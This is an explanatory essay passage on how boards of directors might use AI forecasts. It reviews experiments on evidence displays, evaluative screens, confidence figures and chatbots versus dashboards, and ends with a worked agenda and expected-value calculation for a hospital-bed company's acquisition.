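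For example, the hospital-bed company's software might report that "customer concentration" lowers the chance of a successful purchase by eight percentage points. To check this claim, a director would need an analyst to spend several days rebuilding the forecast. If the software instead listed the two customers whose contracts end this year and showed the relevant clauses, she could check it in ten minutes. She would still not learn about a third contract that the software had missed.

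In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) looked at how people use evidence and explanations together. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and stated its certainty. Some participants also got an explanation of the verdict, and others got an explanation of the model's uncertainty. Everyone could open two documents on the same screen, then either use the verdict or ask for more research.

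Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and neither type of explanation made a significant difference. They said they relied on the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than on anything else. About two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. This may be partly because the documents were easy to reach, but the researchers also told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable.

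Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. Among participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Reading less did no detectable harm here, but an explanation can omit a condition that the document contains. Some participants also trusted documents more because they contained statistics, even though they didn't know who had written the documents.

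All participants had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved their decisions. It does support putting a contract clause or table in the board paper itself, because a director is more likely to read it there than behind a link.

### Evaluative screens against recommendation screens

Miller proposed that AI should show evidence for and against each option and leave out the recommendation. Le and colleagues, who include Miller, tested this on the same house-price task. Their tool calculated a "weight of evidence" for each feature *x* of a house and each possible price *h*:

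weight = log [ *P*(*x* | *h*) ÷ *P*(*x* | not *h*) ].

The ratio inside the brackets is the same kind as in the hospital-bed example, where fast growth was twice as likely before a successful purchase as before a failed one. Taking logarithms lets people add up the evidence instead of multiplying ratios, and evidence against an option gets a negative number.

The trial had 302 participants, who each judged 12 houses. The model was wrong about half of them.

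| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 53% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 18% | 24% |
| Squared-error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The evaluative screen therefore led to slightly better judgements in about the same time. But a model that is wrong half the time favours any design that makes people follow it less. The evaluative screen reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points and agreement with right ones by 6.6. Suppose everyone who avoided a wrong answer picked the right one instead, which is the best possible case. The screen would then break even when the model's accuracy *q* satisfied

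20.6 × (1 − *q*) = 6.6 × *q*,

so *q* is about 76%. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, they would get more answers right with the recommendation. This fits the argument that leaving the recommendation out makes most sense when the model has a poor record.

The evidence could also mislead people. For one house it pointed strongly to a medium price when the true price was high, and in a follow-up every participant with the evaluative screen chose medium.

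*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from offering people a model's evidence for and against an answer. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany each estimated the chance that four individuals earned more than the median income, using 20 facts such as their age and education. Participants who could click buttons to see the model's evidence had a squared-error score of 0.230 (lower is better), compared with 0.200 for people without AI and 0.173 for people who saw only the model's estimate. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The differences between groups could be due to chance, partly because each person judged only four cases, but they don't support the prediction that people offered the evidence would do best.

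That group took about 52 seconds per case, compared with 41 for people who saw only the estimate. Only 63% of them opened all the evidence in every round, even though they could earn up to £6 for accurate answers. When they described their reasoning, they mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the individuals, compared with 3.1 for people without AI. The evidence may have replaced some of their own thinking.

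Le and colleagues showed people the evidence by default. In Kornowicz's trial, one group had to ask for the evidence and another saw all of it immediately, but neither group did significantly better than people without AI. His model was only slightly more accurate than his participants, which left less room for improvement. Miller intended the design for infrequent, high-stakes decisions, but neither trial tested one, and neither used experts.

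### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Two designs can produce equally accurate decisions but different kinds of error. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Most of them had help from an AI that was 70% accurate. It gave some people a recommendation and others only evidence to explore. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said yes.

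The researchers measured this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. If *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts and *F* is the share of false ones, then

*d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

*Z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means a lower threshold for saying yes. Compared with having no AI, a recommendation lowered *c* by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation did not significantly change *c*.

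A shift of this size could matter a lot to a company. Suppose a board considers 100 proposals, half of which would succeed. It could approve 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, or 80% and 30%. It would be right about 75 proposals either way, and *d*′ would be the same, but *c* would be 0.32 lower in the second case. If each success gains $30m and each failure loses $40m, the stricter board makes

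35 × $30m − 10 × $40m = $650m,

and the laxer one makes

40 × $30m − 15 × $40m = $600m.

With a loss of $70m per failure, the figures would be $350m and $150m. If the losses were small, the lower threshold would be better. A company that compared two interfaces only by accuracy would miss this difference.

The evaluative version was the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle versus 28.9 for a plain recommendation. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but recommendations lowered their threshold as much as other people's. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. This is plausible, but all their participants were laypeople with varying knowledge, so it may not hold for professionals.

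### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A company could ask executives to write down their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. The "update" version of the meal experiment worked this way, and it did about as well as the other forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people decided better when they saw the AI's recommendation only after making their own decision.

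Other studies suggest a trade-off between showing people the AI's answer first and having them judge first. According to a review by Le and colleagues, people who see the AI's answer first are faster and more confident, but more likely to anchor on it. One study in the review found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders. In studies of X-ray images, radiologists who judged first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

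The earlier example of 100 decisions shows how these effects can cancel out. The executive and the model together get 60 + 20*a* + 10*b* decisions right, where *a* is how often she accepts the model's answer when only it is right, and *b* is how often she keeps her own when only she is right. Suppose seeing the model's answer first gives *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5, so they get 81 right. If judging first raises *b* to 0.7 but lowers *a* to 0.7, they still get 81 right, because she keeps two more of her own right answers but rejects two more of the model's.

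A written first estimate is useful even if it doesn't change the decision, because it lets the company measure *a* and *b*. The judge-advisor studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use first answers this way. But such studies can't show whether people would have done better by seeing the advice first, unless some participants see it first.

### Confidence figures

People respond to an AI's stated confidence even when it is unrelated to the AI's accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues chose claims so that half of the AI's verdicts were wrong at both high and low certainty. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. They couldn't have known that the stated certainty was useless, and their response would have been sensible with a calibrated model. A company should therefore test a model's stated confidence against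 past outcomes before showing it to directors.

Showing accurate confidence may not be enough either. In the meal experiment, some participants saw the explanation and, whenever the AI was uncertain, its confidence level too. Adding the confidence level made no significant difference, as in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

Using confidence to decide what people see may work better. Kornowicz describes a study by Ma and colleagues in which the AI gave a recommendation only when it was more likely than the person to be right, and otherwise gave just an explanation. People thought more independently and relied less on wrong advice. Kornowicz also describes a study by Cresswell and colleagues in which people classified images more accurately when they saw a short list of the most likely answers. Both designs need a record of when the model is right, which a company would have for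 loans but not for acquisitions.

### Chatbots and dashboards

Executives increasingly have to choose between asking a chatbot about company data and reading the data on a dashboard. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a study of 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries, about a fifth of them in upper management. The chatbot was based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and used the same simulated factory data as the dashboard. Each manager used either the chatbot or the dashboard for three tasks of increasing difficulty.

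| Average accuracy score | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest task | 93% | 86% |
| Middle task | 87% | 83% |
| Hardest task | 47% | 50% |

Managers found the chatbot less mentally demanding on all three tasks, though the difference was smaller on the harder ones. It was also quicker on easier tasks. But overall accuracy did not differ significantly, and the chatbot's advantage on the easiest task disappeared on the hardest. Figliè and colleagues think complex tasks require people to compare several figures at once, which is easier when the figures stay on screen than when they are scattered through a conversation.

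All the managers did the tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the change. Managers who rated their own data skills as low did about 12 points better with the chatbot, but the researchers' preplanned test did not confirm that data skills changed the effect. Newer models might do better. For now, it seems sensible to let executives use a chatbot to find a figure, and to put the main comparison in a table that everyone in the meeting can see.

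### Discussion, structured ratings and dissent

Boards decide in groups, but the trials of forcing, evaluative screens, evidence and chatbots described above all tested people working alone. Researchers have begun to study groups, and Raees and Papangelis list a study that compared groups with individuals who used AI to assess the risk that criminals would reoffend. A board's job is harder than assessing one person's risk because the board also chooses the options and the goal.

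The Nvidia experiment offers some support for talking with peers instead of using ChatGPT. But it can't show whether discussion corrects an AI's mistakes or spreads them, as might happen if five directors had all read the same memo.

Better evidence supports structured ratings, which the Mediating Assessments Protocol uses, but that evidence comes from hiring. Kahneman and colleagues did not test the protocol with AI-written papers.

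A board could also assign a director to argue against the AI's advice. This is sensible, but none of the trials above tested it, and a director who argues against the advice because she was assigned to may be less convincing than one who really opposes it. The board would probably learn more by giving someone time to look for facts that the analysis left out.

### An agenda for one acquisition

The hospital-bed company could use the following agenda to decide whether to buy the monitoring-software firm. Each step has some support, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

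| Step | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| **Two weeks before:** the directors agree what success would gain and failure would lose, and calculate the chance of success they need. | Indirect. Recommendations lowered people's thresholds in one experiment, which did not test fixing a threshold in advance. |
| **Before the papers go out:** each director privately writes down a chance of success and the reasons for it. | Mixed. People accept fewer wrong answers but may reject more right ones. |
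| **In the papers:** staff set out the evidence for and against buying and licensing, with extracts from the contracts and no recommendation. | Mixed for leaving out the recommendation, with one favourable trial and one that found no benefit. Moderate for putting evidence where people will read it. |
| **Before the meeting:** staff check the facts most likely to change the decision. | Limited. The cost-benefit account of explanations supports making checks cheap, but the trials did not involve business decisions. |
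| **First half of the meeting:** directors rate each main question separately, then discuss the ratings. | Good in hiring, weak in strategy. The support for discussion with peers comes from one share-price experiment. |
| **Second half:** the chair reveals the model's forecast and its past record, and a formula combines the evidence. | Strong for repeated predictions, indirect for a single acquisition. |
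| **After the vote:** the company records every forecast and compares it with events as they happen. | Suggestive. Studies that gave people feedback had better results, but they may have differed in other ways. |

The purchase would make $50m if it succeeded and lose $50m if it failed, so the board needs more than a 50% chance of success to buy. Suppose the five directors write down 40%, 50%, 55%, 65% and 70%, which average 56%. The model's estimate is 60%. Any weighted average of the two is above 50%, so the board can choose to buy without arguing about how much to trust the model.

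The two expiring contracts matter much more. They halved the odds in the original calculation, which came to 1.5, or 60%. If both customers sign renewals before the meeting, the odds double to 3, or 75%, and buying is worth $25m on average. If both say they are leaving, the news might be only a quarter as likely before a success as before a failure. The odds then fall to

1 × 2 × 3 × ¼ × ½ = 0.75,

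or 43%, and buying would lose about $7m on average.

A director who still disagrees might point out that the calculation leaves out the founder's wish to retire, which could matter if his knowledge is essential to the software. The board could then make part of the price depend on his staying for two years, so it would not have to vote on how much his departure would matter.

If the directors have only half an hour, they should spend it on the contracts. They can write down their estimates in a few minutes beforehand and skip the evaluative screen, but they shouldn't vote until someone has spoken to the two customers.
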